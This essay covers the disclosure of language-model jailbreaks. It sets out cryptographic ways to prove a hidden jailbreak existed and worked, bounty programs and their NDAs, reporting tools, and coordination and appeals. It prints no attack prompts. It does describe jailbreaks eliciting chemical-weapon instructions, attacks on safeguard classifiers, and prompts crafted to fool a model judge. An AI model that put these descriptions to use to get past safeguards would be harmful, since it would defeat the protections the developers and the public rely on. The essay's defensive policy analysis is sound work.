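A finder who withholds a jailbreak, as Pliny did in July 2026, can still back up the claim. Cryptography makes it easy to prove that someone held a particular text on a particular date. Proving that the text works as an attack is harder and usually requires someone to run it.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash commitment is a short fingerprint, published now, that later proves what a hidden text said. It works as follows:

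1. The finder writes a report, m, which includes the exact prompt, the affected model and the finder's name.
2. The finder's computer generates a random 256-bit value, r. The finder keeps both r and m secret.
3. The finder publishes c = H(r ∥ m). H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ∥ means joining two strings end to end.
4. Later, the finder reveals r and m to anyone who needs to check them. That person recomputes the hash and compares it with c.

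A commitment should be hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing useful about m, and binding, meaning that the finder can't later substitute a different report that matches c. Doing so would require two inputs with the same hash.

The random value r keeps a guessable text hidden. Suppose the finder hashes only the prompt, and an attacker has collected a million old jailbreaks from web archives. A laptop can hash all of them in seconds, and a match would show the attacker which one the finder believes still works. The attacker could do this without sending the model any suspicious requests. If the hash also includes r, the attacker would have to guess r too, and it has about 10^77 possible values.

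If r leaks, the attacker can search the archives this way again, but a prompt that isn't in any archive stays hidden. If the finder loses r, nobody can check the commitment.

### What a commitment proves

A commitment proves that the text existed by the time c appeared. If the report includes the finder's name, no one else can copy c and claim the finding once the finder reveals it. But the commitment doesn't prove that the finder wrote the prompt rather than copying it from a forum, or that the prompt ever worked.

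In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used commitments for software flaws that an Anthropic model had found. Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so the team published hashes of 15 reports and exploits and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. The team acknowledges in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty".

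Anthropic has since turned this into a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each entry starts with only a hash and a date. The company adds the severity ratings after it sends the report to the maintainer, and the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. It never removes a hash, even if it withdraws a published report altogether and takes down the text.

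Keeping every hash also makes it harder to cheat by revealing commitments selectively. A jailbreaker could commit to 1,000 untested prompts and reveal only the one that later turned out to work. If the other 999 commitments are visible under the same name, the success looks much less impressive.

The ledger has two weaknesses as a model for jailbreaks. First, the hashed fields don't include a random value. This probably matters little for a long technical report, since anyone trying to guess the contents would need the exact wording and creation time, but it could matter a lot for a short prompt. Second, the dates are less reliable than the hashes. Anthropic takes the dates from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider can rely only on the date of the earliest independent copy of the ledger.

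*Zer0n* (Parmar, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses a blockchain to date findings. In the prototype, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro looks for software flaws, and a server hashes its report and logs the hash on a test network of the Avalanche blockchain. The analysis and the report stay on the operator's machines. Logging made the whole process 22.9% slower, from 12.4 to 15.2 seconds. The blockchain took about another 14 seconds to confirm each entry, but the analysis didn't have to wait for this.

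Zer0n's hash shows only that nobody has changed a report since the system logged it, which falls short of the "mathematically verifiable" security reports that Parmar and colleagues hope for. About 22% of the flaws that Zer0n reported in testing weren't real, and a false report gets a valid hash too. The design also assumes that the server and its connection to Gemini are trustworthy until the hash exists, so a dishonest operator could edit a report before then. Like Anthropic's ledger, Zer0n hashes the report without adding a random value.

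### Transparency logs

A finder who doesn't want to use a blockchain can put commitments in a transparency log, a public list that its operator can add to but can't secretly rewrite. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system from 2013 that logs the certificates browsers use to check websites' identities.

The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, called the root, covers the whole log. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million, the operator supplies only about 20 hashes. The operator can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

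A dishonest operator could still show different people different versions of the log, but independent monitors can catch this by comparing the roots they have received. Someone who steals the operator's signing key can also sign a false version, which monitors can catch in the same way, but the stolen key would not reveal any hidden text. An operator can also shut a log down, so the log is tamper-evident but not irreversible.

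In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compare ways to log what AI agents do. A transparency log requires the parties to a dispute to have agreed in advance on an operator they trust. A blockchain avoids this requirement, and they estimate that recording 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on one of the cheaper chains. But they didn't test their system against a transparency log, and they acknowledge that a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already agree on an auditor. A finder and a developer who trust the same tester already have such an auditor.

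Neither kind of log can show what someone left out. A jailbreaker who records one success and omits 500 failures will have a valid but misleading record.

### Testers and sealed hardware

The simplest way to confirm that a hidden jailbreak works is to give it to a trusted tester. The tester checks that r and m match the published c, then runs the prompt many times and signs a statement giving c, the model, the date, and the numbers of attempts and successes. Readers can then link the result to the commitment without seeing the prompt.

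Anthropic does something similar for software flaws, having six outside firms try to reproduce its models' findings. By November 2, the firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed. Anthropic chose and engaged the firms, but their results still provide evidence that thousands of hashes alone could not. Readers have to trust the tester's honesty, and the finder has to trust its security, since a thief could forge confirmations with a leaked signing key and a leaked report would reveal the attack.

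Sealed hardware could reduce the number of people who see the prompt. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor signs a statement identifying the program that ran there, a process called remote attestation. A finder could load the prompt into a published testing program that runs in this area, queries the model, scores the answers and releases only c and the success rate.

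Running the test on attested hardware replaces trust in a tester with trust in the chip's maker and in the program. If the model is hosted, its developer also sees the prompt arrive and could block it before the test is finished. If an attestation key leaks, a thief can forge successful tests, though the key alone doesn't reveal the prompt. Researchers extracted such keys from Intel chips in a 2018 attack called Foreshadow. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using attested hardware to ensure that an agent's log is complete, but they haven't built it.

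A program also has to decide what counts as a harmful answer. If it uses a language model as the judge, a finder could write a prompt that fools the judge instead of breaking the model under test.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it. For example, someone who finds a security flaw could prove that some input makes a program fail without revealing the input.

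*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) explains how a zero-knowledge proof differs from a commitment in contests where the organizer plants a bug for people to find. A commitment lets the organizer show after the contest that the bug was there all along, while a zero-knowledge proof lets the organizer show that it is there before anyone starts looking.

Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, produced such proofs for three software flaws that were already public.

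| Program | Time to run the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | 1 hour 22 minutes | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 36 hours 45 minutes | 460 GB |

The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from servers' memory. The proofs leaked a little information, such as an upper limit on how many steps the program took before it failed. They were also interactive, so the prover and the checker had to exchange messages. An outsider who reads a transcript later has less reason to be convinced, because the two may have worked together to fake it.

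Other systems produce a proof that anyone can check at any time. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how such systems could prove that an attack on a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, would succeed. Smart contracts are close to an ideal case because the program is public, the same input always has the same effect, and success is easy to define, for instance as emptying an account.

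### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026, Google tried the method on a new attack. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind Bitcoin and Ethereum with far fewer resources than earlier work had suggested. The team withheld the central circuit, the sequence of operations such a computer would run. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) argued that unsupported estimates could themselves damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, so the team needed to prove its claims.

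*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* describes how its team published a SHA-256 hash of the circuit and a zero-knowledge proof that the circuit met the stated limits and gave correct results on about 9,000 random inputs. The team generated the inputs from the circuit itself, which made it hard to choose easy ones.

Within weeks, the security company Trail of Bits found bugs in the program Google had used to check the circuit. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the company used them to forge a proof that a circuit needed none of the most resource-intensive operations, when it actually used about six million. Google's original verification code accepted the forgery. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs still require trust, but in software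 and cryptography instead of experts' opinions. It found the bugs only because Google had published the checking program, which is a good reason to insist that others do the same.

On June 1, about two months after Google announced its secret circuits, the French researcher André Schrottenloher published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), with circuits that need similar resources. Craig Gidney, one of Google's authors, had expected this and explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the team's earlier papers already contained the main ideas. Gidney adds that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, makes the solution easier to find because they know it exists, and shows criminals whom to threaten for it. Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly."

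That conclusion is less convincing for jailbreaks. Nobody has a quantum computer that could run Google's circuits, whereas anyone with an account can use a working jailbreak the same day. Revealing that a jailbreak exists also gives away less, since people already assume that every model has some. But the warnings about attention and coercion still apply, to a signed hash commitment as well as to a zero-knowledge proof. A finder worried about threats could commit anonymously and put their name only inside the hidden report.

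### Proofs about large models

To prove a jailbreak in zero knowledge, the finder has to prove the calculations a model performs when it answers. This has become faster but still takes substantial computation. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that one system took 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a November survey, reports roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for recent systems, or between 10 seconds and 7.5 minutes for the same answer. In the systems that reported a comparison, proving a calculation took about 10 to 1,000 times as long as running it.

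Faster methods give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an existing zero-knowledge system to prove an answer from Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method commits to the whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds and then proves a sample of it. Its proof is about 18 times as large and includes some of the model's parameters, which a company with a secret model might not accept.

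Secrecy about the model is a bigger obstacle than cost. To produce the proof, a finder needs the model's parameters, but only the developer of a hosted model has those or its safeguard classifiers. A finder can therefore use this method without the developer's help only for open-weight models. The developer of a hosted model could commit to the model's parameters in advance and later prove which model wrote a disputed answer. That would have helped with the Fable 5 screenshots, but only if Anthropic had agreed to do it.

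Even a perfect proof would show only that one run produced one answer. It wouldn't show how many times the finder tried, and someone would still have to judge whether the answer was dangerous. For most jailbreaks, a tester can answer those questions sooner and with less effort.

### Encrypted text on a permanent ledger

A finder could publish an encrypted copy of the whole report instead of only a hash, and control who gets the key. This guards against losing the report, but unlike a hash, the encrypted copy contains the full text. If it is on a permanent ledger, anyone can copy it now and read it later if the key leaks or the encryption fails.

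**Destroying the key** makes the encrypted text unreadable, which is one answer to the legal duties to delete discussed earlier. Nobody can prove that every copy of the key is gone, so readers have to trust that it is. The key also has to be independent of other keys. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, a master secret generates a key for each batch of events, and the batch key generates one for each event. Anyone who still has the batch key can regenerate a deleted event key, and a leaked batch key exposes the whole batch. A separate random key for each jailbreak would avoid both problems.

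**Splitting the key** prevents any single holder from opening the text. With a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, a finder can divide a key among five people so that any three can rebuild it, while two learn nothing about it. If each person independently has a 5% chance of leaking their share, the chance that three or more leak is about 0.1%. The chance of losing the key is the same if each person independently has a 5% chance of losing their share. Destroying the key requires at least three of the five to delete their shares before anyone has rebuilt it.

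**Time-lock encryption** opens a text after a chosen delay. One version hides the key behind a calculation that computers can't speed up by working in parallel, but its delay is hard to predict. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle in 1999 that was supposed to take about 35 years, but the programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. Another version relies on a group of organizations, such as the League of Entropy, to release the values needed to open the texts on a schedule. If enough members collude or have their keys stolen, someone can open the texts early. If the group shuts down first, the texts may never open.

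Time-locks are a poor fit for jailbreaks even when they work perfectly. The finder has to choose the release date before knowing whether developers will have fixed the flaw by then, and can't postpone or cancel the release once the encrypted text is public.

**Redactable blockchains** allow some changes to old entries. *Redactable Blockchain* (Ateniese et al., 2017) replaces the usual link between blocks with a chameleon hash, which lets whoever holds a secret key change a block's contents and keep the same hash. One organization can hold the key, or several can share it. Anyone who steals it can change old entries without breaking the chain. The method can't erase copies people have already saved, and a finder can't add it to an existing chain such as Bitcoin unless the network changes its rules.

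| Design | Who must be trusted | If the key leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyable key | Everyone who has held a copy | Anyone with the encrypted text can read it |
| Key split three of five ways | Any three of the five holders | One or two leaked shares reveal nothing, but three reveal the text |
| Time-lock puzzle | Whoever estimated the difficulty and created the puzzle | The text opens early |
| Scheduled release by a group | Enough members to block early release and keep the service running | Enough leaked keys open every text locked to that service |
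| Redactable blockchain | The holders of the editing key | A thief can alter or remove entries |

Future code-breaking threatens some kinds of encryption more than others. People often encrypt a text with one method and send the key using elliptic-curve cryptography, which Google's circuits would break. Babbush and Neven estimate that this would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. Gidney thinks the chance of such a machine within years is above 10% but below 50%. Newer methods are designed to resist quantum attacks, but a finder can't upgrade the encryption on copies already on a ledger.

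By the time someone breaks the encryption, a jailbreak prompt may no longer work on any model worth attacking. The harmful output it produced could still be dangerous, so that output doesn't belong on a permanent ledger, even encrypted.

### A timeline for one jailbreak

Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak of a hosted model. They write a short description that leaves out the method and a full report that contains the prompt. They then commit to each document separately, using a different random value for each, so they can later reveal the description without exposing the report.

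| Day | Step | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The finder publishes both commitments on a blockchain | No, but they don't reveal the attack |
| 1 | The finder sends the full report and its random value to the developer | No. The developer can delete the file, but its staff have read it |
| 19 | The developer updates a classifier | Yes. It can withdraw or relax the update |
| 26 | A tester tries the prompt against the old and new safeguards and signs the results | Partly. The tester can correct the results but has already seen the prompt |
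| 45 | The finder posts the description, its random value and the test results on a website | Partly. The finder can take them down, but copies may remain |

On day 26, the tester can confirm the original attack only if the developer has kept the old safeguards available for testing. If the prompt succeeds in 31 of 50 attempts against the old safeguards and in none of 100 against the new ones, the public summary should give those counts, because zero successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

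Suppose the finder learns on day 40 that the prompt also works on another company's model. The finder can report it to that company and postpone the public summary without changing anything on the blockchain. If the finder had put the prompt itself on the blockchain on day 0, or time-locked it to open on day 45, attackers could use it on the second model before its developer had a fix.

The finder never has to publish the full report, but someone must keep both the report and its random value. The finder could leave an encrypted copy with the tester and split the key among several people. This keeps even the encrypted text off the ledger, and the tester can delete the encrypted copy.

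## Who receives reports and who may publish them

Someone who finds a jailbreak but doesn't publish the prompt still has to get it to someone who can fix the flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but only if the finder agrees not to disclose them. Anthropic also runs a program for cyber jailbreaks, which doesn't have that condition. Several other developers offer only an email address or a feedback button, and many jailbreakers post on social media instead.

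### What each developer accepts

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programs for jailbreaks that get their models to help with biological weapons. Participants must apply or be invited, and must sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, a winning prompt had to get the model to answer five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The NDA covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". OpenAI later doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6 to the program.

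Anthropic's bug bounty program pays up to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a comparison posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that forbid participants from disclosing any jailbreak without Anthropic's express consent, even after the company has resolved it.

The cyber program that Anthropic launched after the Fable 5 shutdown is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. It said it was creating a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock.

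Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's two programs better than the severity of the risks does. The timing supports them, since the cyber program followed a government order. But one reason to be more careful with biology is that instructions for a weapon stay dangerous after the model is fixed.

| Channel | Who can use it | Reward | Limits on publishing |
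|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | NDA covering all findings |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | NDA, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber program | Anyone | None | Timing agreed with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's email address for jailbreaks | Anyone | None stated | Unclear |

The last row comes from Anthropic's ordinary security bounty. In terms dated May 7, 2026, Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. It supports their right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing that they may. The program excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them, so someone who reports one there can't be sure that any of these terms apply.

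OpenAI has a separate Safety Bug Bounty, mostly for AI agents that cause harm. It excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. According to the forum comparison, submitted flaws must also be reproducible at least half the time. A jailbreak that works one time in five would not qualify, even though an attacker can try it again.

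OpenAI's bug bounty now offers up to $172,000 for exceptional critical software flaws, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is more than three times the top reward for a biology jailbreak.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs or have no such program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's two alternatives, neither of which had a place to describe how a jailbreak works. One was a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content, which gave no acknowledgment or way to follow up. The other was a legal complaint form with a warning that Google might take no action. SpaceXAI gives an email address for problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The report included redacted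 evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon.

Many people who find jailbreaks go straight to the public. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, FLARE-AI lead author Shayne Longpre describes the situation as "a little bit of the Wild West". Some jailbreakers post their methods on X, and others tell only one of several affected companies. Some tell nobody, because they fear a ban or prosecution for breaking a developer's terms of use.

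### Silence, grading and warnings to other companies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main complaint is that the NDAs, unlike a conventional embargo, never expire. Unless the developer consents, a finder may have to stay silent for years about a flaw the developer fixed in a week. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

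The company that receives a report also grades it, often against criteria the finder can't see. A finding that one developer puts in its top category may barely interest another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that FAR.AI tests models for several developers and knows many of their staff, yet the companies still dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

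The NDAs also leave it unclear whether a finder may warn other companies. Suppose a participant in OpenAI's bounty finds that the winning prompt also works on a Google model. The prompt is confidential, and none of the terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote clearly allows the participant to send it to Google. This is probably the most harmful of the three problems, because the most dangerous jailbreaks are the ones most likely to work on several models.

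Developers may also have a legal reason to ignore reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning from legal scholars that a company's records of its models' risks could help people sue it for negligence. This doesn't show that SpaceXAI or anyone else ignored a report for that reason, since reports would also go unanswered if too few staff were assigned to read them. A finder can weaken the incentive by sending a copy to an independent body, so that evidence of the warning exists whatever the developer does.

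Both critics have a stake in the subject. Barton-Cooper has run into these problems as a jailbreaker, and an outside body that grades jailbreaks would need testers like Gleave's organization. But the companies wrote the contract terms that the critics quote.

### Why developers want secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before the fix could cause serious harm, which is the most important reason for secrecy. An NDA lets the developer sue a participant who publishes early. The threat of a lawsuit may stop someone from posting the prompt, though it can't remove the prompt from the internet afterward.

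Bounties also give outsiders access to things the public doesn't have. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (May 2025) describes a program in which participants attacked safeguard classifiers it had not yet deployed publicly. If participants had published their results, attackers could have prepared for the new classifiers before launch. Answers to the test questions may also be dangerous in themselves.

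A developer could reasonably want some of this secrecy to continue after a fix. A new classifier may block the reported prompt but miss a variant, and AI agents have rebuilt many published attacks from research papers. A detailed description released the day after a fix could therefore put customers at risk again.

Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks. It says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a program built around individual bugs is unsuitable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, and the *Rapid Response* experiments support this claim. Even if Google is right about how long fixes take, it could acknowledge reports and give finders somewhere to explain the method.

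These reasons justify keeping prompts and harmful outputs confidential, perhaps for a long time. But they don't justify forbidding a finder to warn another affected company in private or to say, a year after the fix, that a model had a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic sets much firmer deadlines when it reports flaws in other people's software. It aims to publish details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or after a patch, unless it finds a compelling security reason to wait. Publishing exact jailbreak prompts on the same deadline would be unwise, because a software patch usually removes a flaw more completely than a classifier stops a jailbreak. The deadline would be easier to defend for a short notice that leaves out the method.

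### The two-stage proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes that developers can make now, and later an independent organization to handle reports. In the first stage, NDAs would keep exact prompts and harmful outputs secret but allow the high-level publication described earlier once there is a fix or a set period has passed. Finders could tell governments and other affected companies sooner. Developers would accept reports all year and publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply them.

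In the second stage, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, check finders' identities and grade every jailbreak on the same scale. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo. Afterward, it would help finders publish with credit, pay them from a fund financed by the developers, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

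Mozilla's 0DIN already does a small part of this, since it buys jailbreaks of any company's models. In a 2026 blog post, 0DIN counted 130 jailbreaks in its catalog that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The shutdown cut short the Fable 5 tests, so the count of 11 is probably too low. 0DIN was promoting its own catalog, but the post shows that a third party can publish useful comparisons without revealing any prompts.

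The hardest part of the proposal is deciding what counts as "high level". A sentence naming the class of technique would help other developers and give attackers little help, but three pages on how the technique works could let an AI agent rebuild it. If an NDA permits only "high-level" publication, the finder and developer would be left to argue about what that means after the fix, so the agreement should specify how much detail may be published.

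### What FLARE-AI adds

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, because finders often had to complete several different forms to report one flaw. They first compared 12 existing systems. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organizations. Only Anthropic's security form and CERT/CC's form did all three. Anthropic's form covers only Anthropic products, and the program behind it excludes jailbreaks, so CERT/CC's was the only one to offer all three for any company's model.

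The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. Finders wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields. FLARE-AI has 6 required fields and shows others based on early answers, so questions about attackers appear only if someone could misuse the flaw.

A finder can download the finished report without sending it anywhere, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, databases and government agencies. If the report names a particular model, the tool suggests that model's developer. Developers can receive the full technical details while incident databases receive only the public information. This suits jailbreaks because the exact prompt can go to the people who have to fix the flaw, and a general notice to everyone else.

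FLARE-AI doesn't keep the reports by default, which gives attackers one less target. But every recipient of the full prompt could leak it. The tool also can't make recipients act on a report, so a finder who reaches five companies in one submission may get only automated replies.

### Outputs that are illegal to possess

Some jailbreak reports would be illegal to send. If a jailbreak makes an image model produce child sexual abuse material, a finder who saves the output as evidence may commit a crime by possessing it, whatever their motive, and the person who opens the report may too. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this in its form, although Google directs such reports to a separate legal channel.

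FLARE-AI first asks whether a report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, FLARE-AI stops the report and directs the finder to specialist authorities. Child safety organizations suggested two separate reports. In the first, the finder would receive guidance on submitting the evidence to a body such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The second would name the model and the type of failure but contain none of the material. Some experts also wanted to remove the second report's free-text boxes, because even a detailed description could be illegal.

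Weapons information can raise similar problems. In Britain, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offense unless the person has a reasonable excuse. A researcher reporting a flaw may well have one, but would have to rely on a court to accept it.

Illegal output should never go into a permanent record, because every computer that stores the record would hold it. A hash commitment should not cover the output either, because the finder would have to keep the illegal file to prove later what it contained. The commitment should cover only a written report that leaves the material out.

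### One jailbreak, many companies

Since 1988, CERT/CC has coordinated the response to software flaws that affect several vendors. It opens a case, works out which vendors may be affected and gives them the report in confidence. The vendors, the finder and CERT/CC can then discuss the flaw and agree on a publication date. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, even if some vendors have no patch. It can change the date, but no single vendor can block publication alone.

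The method can work on a large scale, though secrecy rarely lasts long. In 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses. Many vendors released patches on the same day, July 8. Kaminsky planned to withhold the details until a conference in August, but other researchers worked them out, and they were public within two weeks. Many administrators still hadn't installed the patches by then.

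FLARE-AI can send reports directly into CERT/CC's process. CERT/CC could use the same procedure for a jailbreak that affects several models, but it would need to change what it publishes. Its notices usually list the version customers should install, which doesn't help users of a hosted model. A jailbreak notice could instead list the affected models and the dates of the fixes, and link to independent test results.

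The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers founded in 2023, offers a more private route. Its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities under an agreement the forum arranged. A jailbreak reported to one member could reach the others without the finder contacting each company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of developers sharing reports with competitors, though outsiders would see little of any confidential sharing. The agreement doesn't cover developers that haven't joined the forum, and the forum can't publish on a finder's behalf against its members' wishes.

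The US government is setting up a third route, a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities run by several agencies, under Section 2(d) of the June 2, 2026, executive order on advanced AI. As part of a commitment to share information about safeguards quickly, Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse, notify the government of significant jailbreaks, and share the safeguards it builds in response. Judging by its name, the clearinghouse will probably handle mainly software flaws, such as those AI models find, and Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether the jailbreak notices will go through it.

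More than three weeks after the order, CNAS was still calling for a standing government process for jailbreaks. Under its proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. They would also meet with developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

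### European reporting duties

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report, but mostly after harm has occurred. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, including deaths, serious damage to people's health and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law, a first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring, have a similar duty to report to national authorities.

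A jailbreak that a researcher finds and reports privately would therefore not usually trigger these duties, however dangerous it is. If someone used the same jailbreak to sabotage a power station, the developer would probably have to report it. The Cyber Resilience Act sets a stricter deadline. Since September 2026, it has given makers of software and connected devices 24 hours to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. But that law mainly covers products, and it probably doesn't cover a jailbreak of a chatbot on a website.

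The reports go to regulators and don't automatically become public, but they make it harder for a developer to hide an incident because someone outside the company knows about it. FLARE-AI doesn't currently format its reports for the AI Office or other regulators, so it helps finders more than it helps companies comply with these laws.

### Whether a good channel makes permanence unnecessary

The main argument for a permanent record is that nobody can suppress it. In the earlier worked example, permanence was worth its extra risk only if the chance of suppression was above 18%. Suppose a developer would suppress an embarrassing finding 40% of the time. The finder also tells a coordinator with its own deadline, which independently has a 30% chance of failing to publish. The chance that both fail is then 12%, which is below the threshold. These figures are invented, and the two failures might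 not be independent if the same government pressures both. But a second recipient that is free to publish can provide much of the protection against suppression that permanence is meant to provide, and it can still change its mind about a dangerous detail.

A trusted channel therefore weakens the case for permanently recording the attack text, but barely affects the case for a permanent hash and date, which are easy to publish and give attackers almost no help. If finders routinely published hashes, outsiders could also check whether a clearinghouse's statistics left out inconvenient reports. An NDA that covers all "findings" might forbid even a hash, since it reveals that the finder has found something. The narrower agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want should explicitly allow publishing hashes.

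A failing reporting channel makes suppression more likely, but it also makes the prompt more dangerous to publish. A company that has ignored a report for three months probably hasn't fixed the flaw, so the prompt probably still works on the model its users have. For Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI, for example, a permanent entry could have held a hash of the report, the date, the address it went to and, after 90 days, the fact that only an automated reply had arrived. Including the prompt would have given attackers a way to get the chemical weapon instructions that the report was about.

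A company could easily dismiss a hash, as software vendors often dismissed reports without proof, but an independent tester's signed result would be harder to ignore. If the company ignored that too and attackers were already using the jailbreak, other developers might urgently need the prompt. The finder could send it to them through CERT/CC or, as a last resort, post it on an ordinary web page, which the finder could later take down.

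Threatening permanent publication is also risky for the finder. Anthropic's security terms protect only researchers who report unconditionally and make no threats about disclosure. Someone who puts a time-locked prompt on a blockchain and then tells Anthropic it has 45 days could easily lose that protection. They also couldn't grant an extension if the company were making honest progress.

### Who decides, and how to appeal

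After a finder deposits a sealed report, someone has to decide when to open it and how much to release. The developer knows the most about the fix but has a reputation to protect. The finder may want credit and can't easily test other companies' models. Under the bounty NDAs, the developer decides by giving or refusing consent.

CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA authorize public disclosure in a way that limits the security risk. The government can test an attack on many models and may know whether criminals are using it. But the NSA also uses software flaws for spying, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a weakness secret. Foreign developers and finders would have further reasons to distrust this arrangement. For ordinary cases, a coordinator such as CERT/CC seems a better choice, with the government supplying evidence about the threat.

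Under the *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* of HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty, a resolved report normally becomes public within 30 days if neither side objects, although individual programs can add requirements. The same default would work for a short notice about a jailbreak, as long as an objection only delayed it for a fixed period. An exact prompt should stay sealed unless someone explicitly decides to release it.

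Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeals process for severity grades. An independent expert would compare the jailbreak with the published criteria, and a developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership. Published statistics would include each override, so a company that kept overruling experts would look bad. A 2024 event at the hacker conference DEF CON set a small precedent. Participants reported flaws in a language model, and an independent panel settled disputes about the flaws, as Longpre and colleagues recount.

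A similar panel could hear appeals about opening a record. Suppose a notice is due on day 45 and the developer objects because one of its products is still vulnerable. Three specialists with no stake in the company would read the sealed report, hear from both sides and have a tester run the prompt on current models. They could release the notice, remove a revealing sentence from it or postpone it for 30 days. The public would see that an appeal had taken place and how many extensions the panel had granted.

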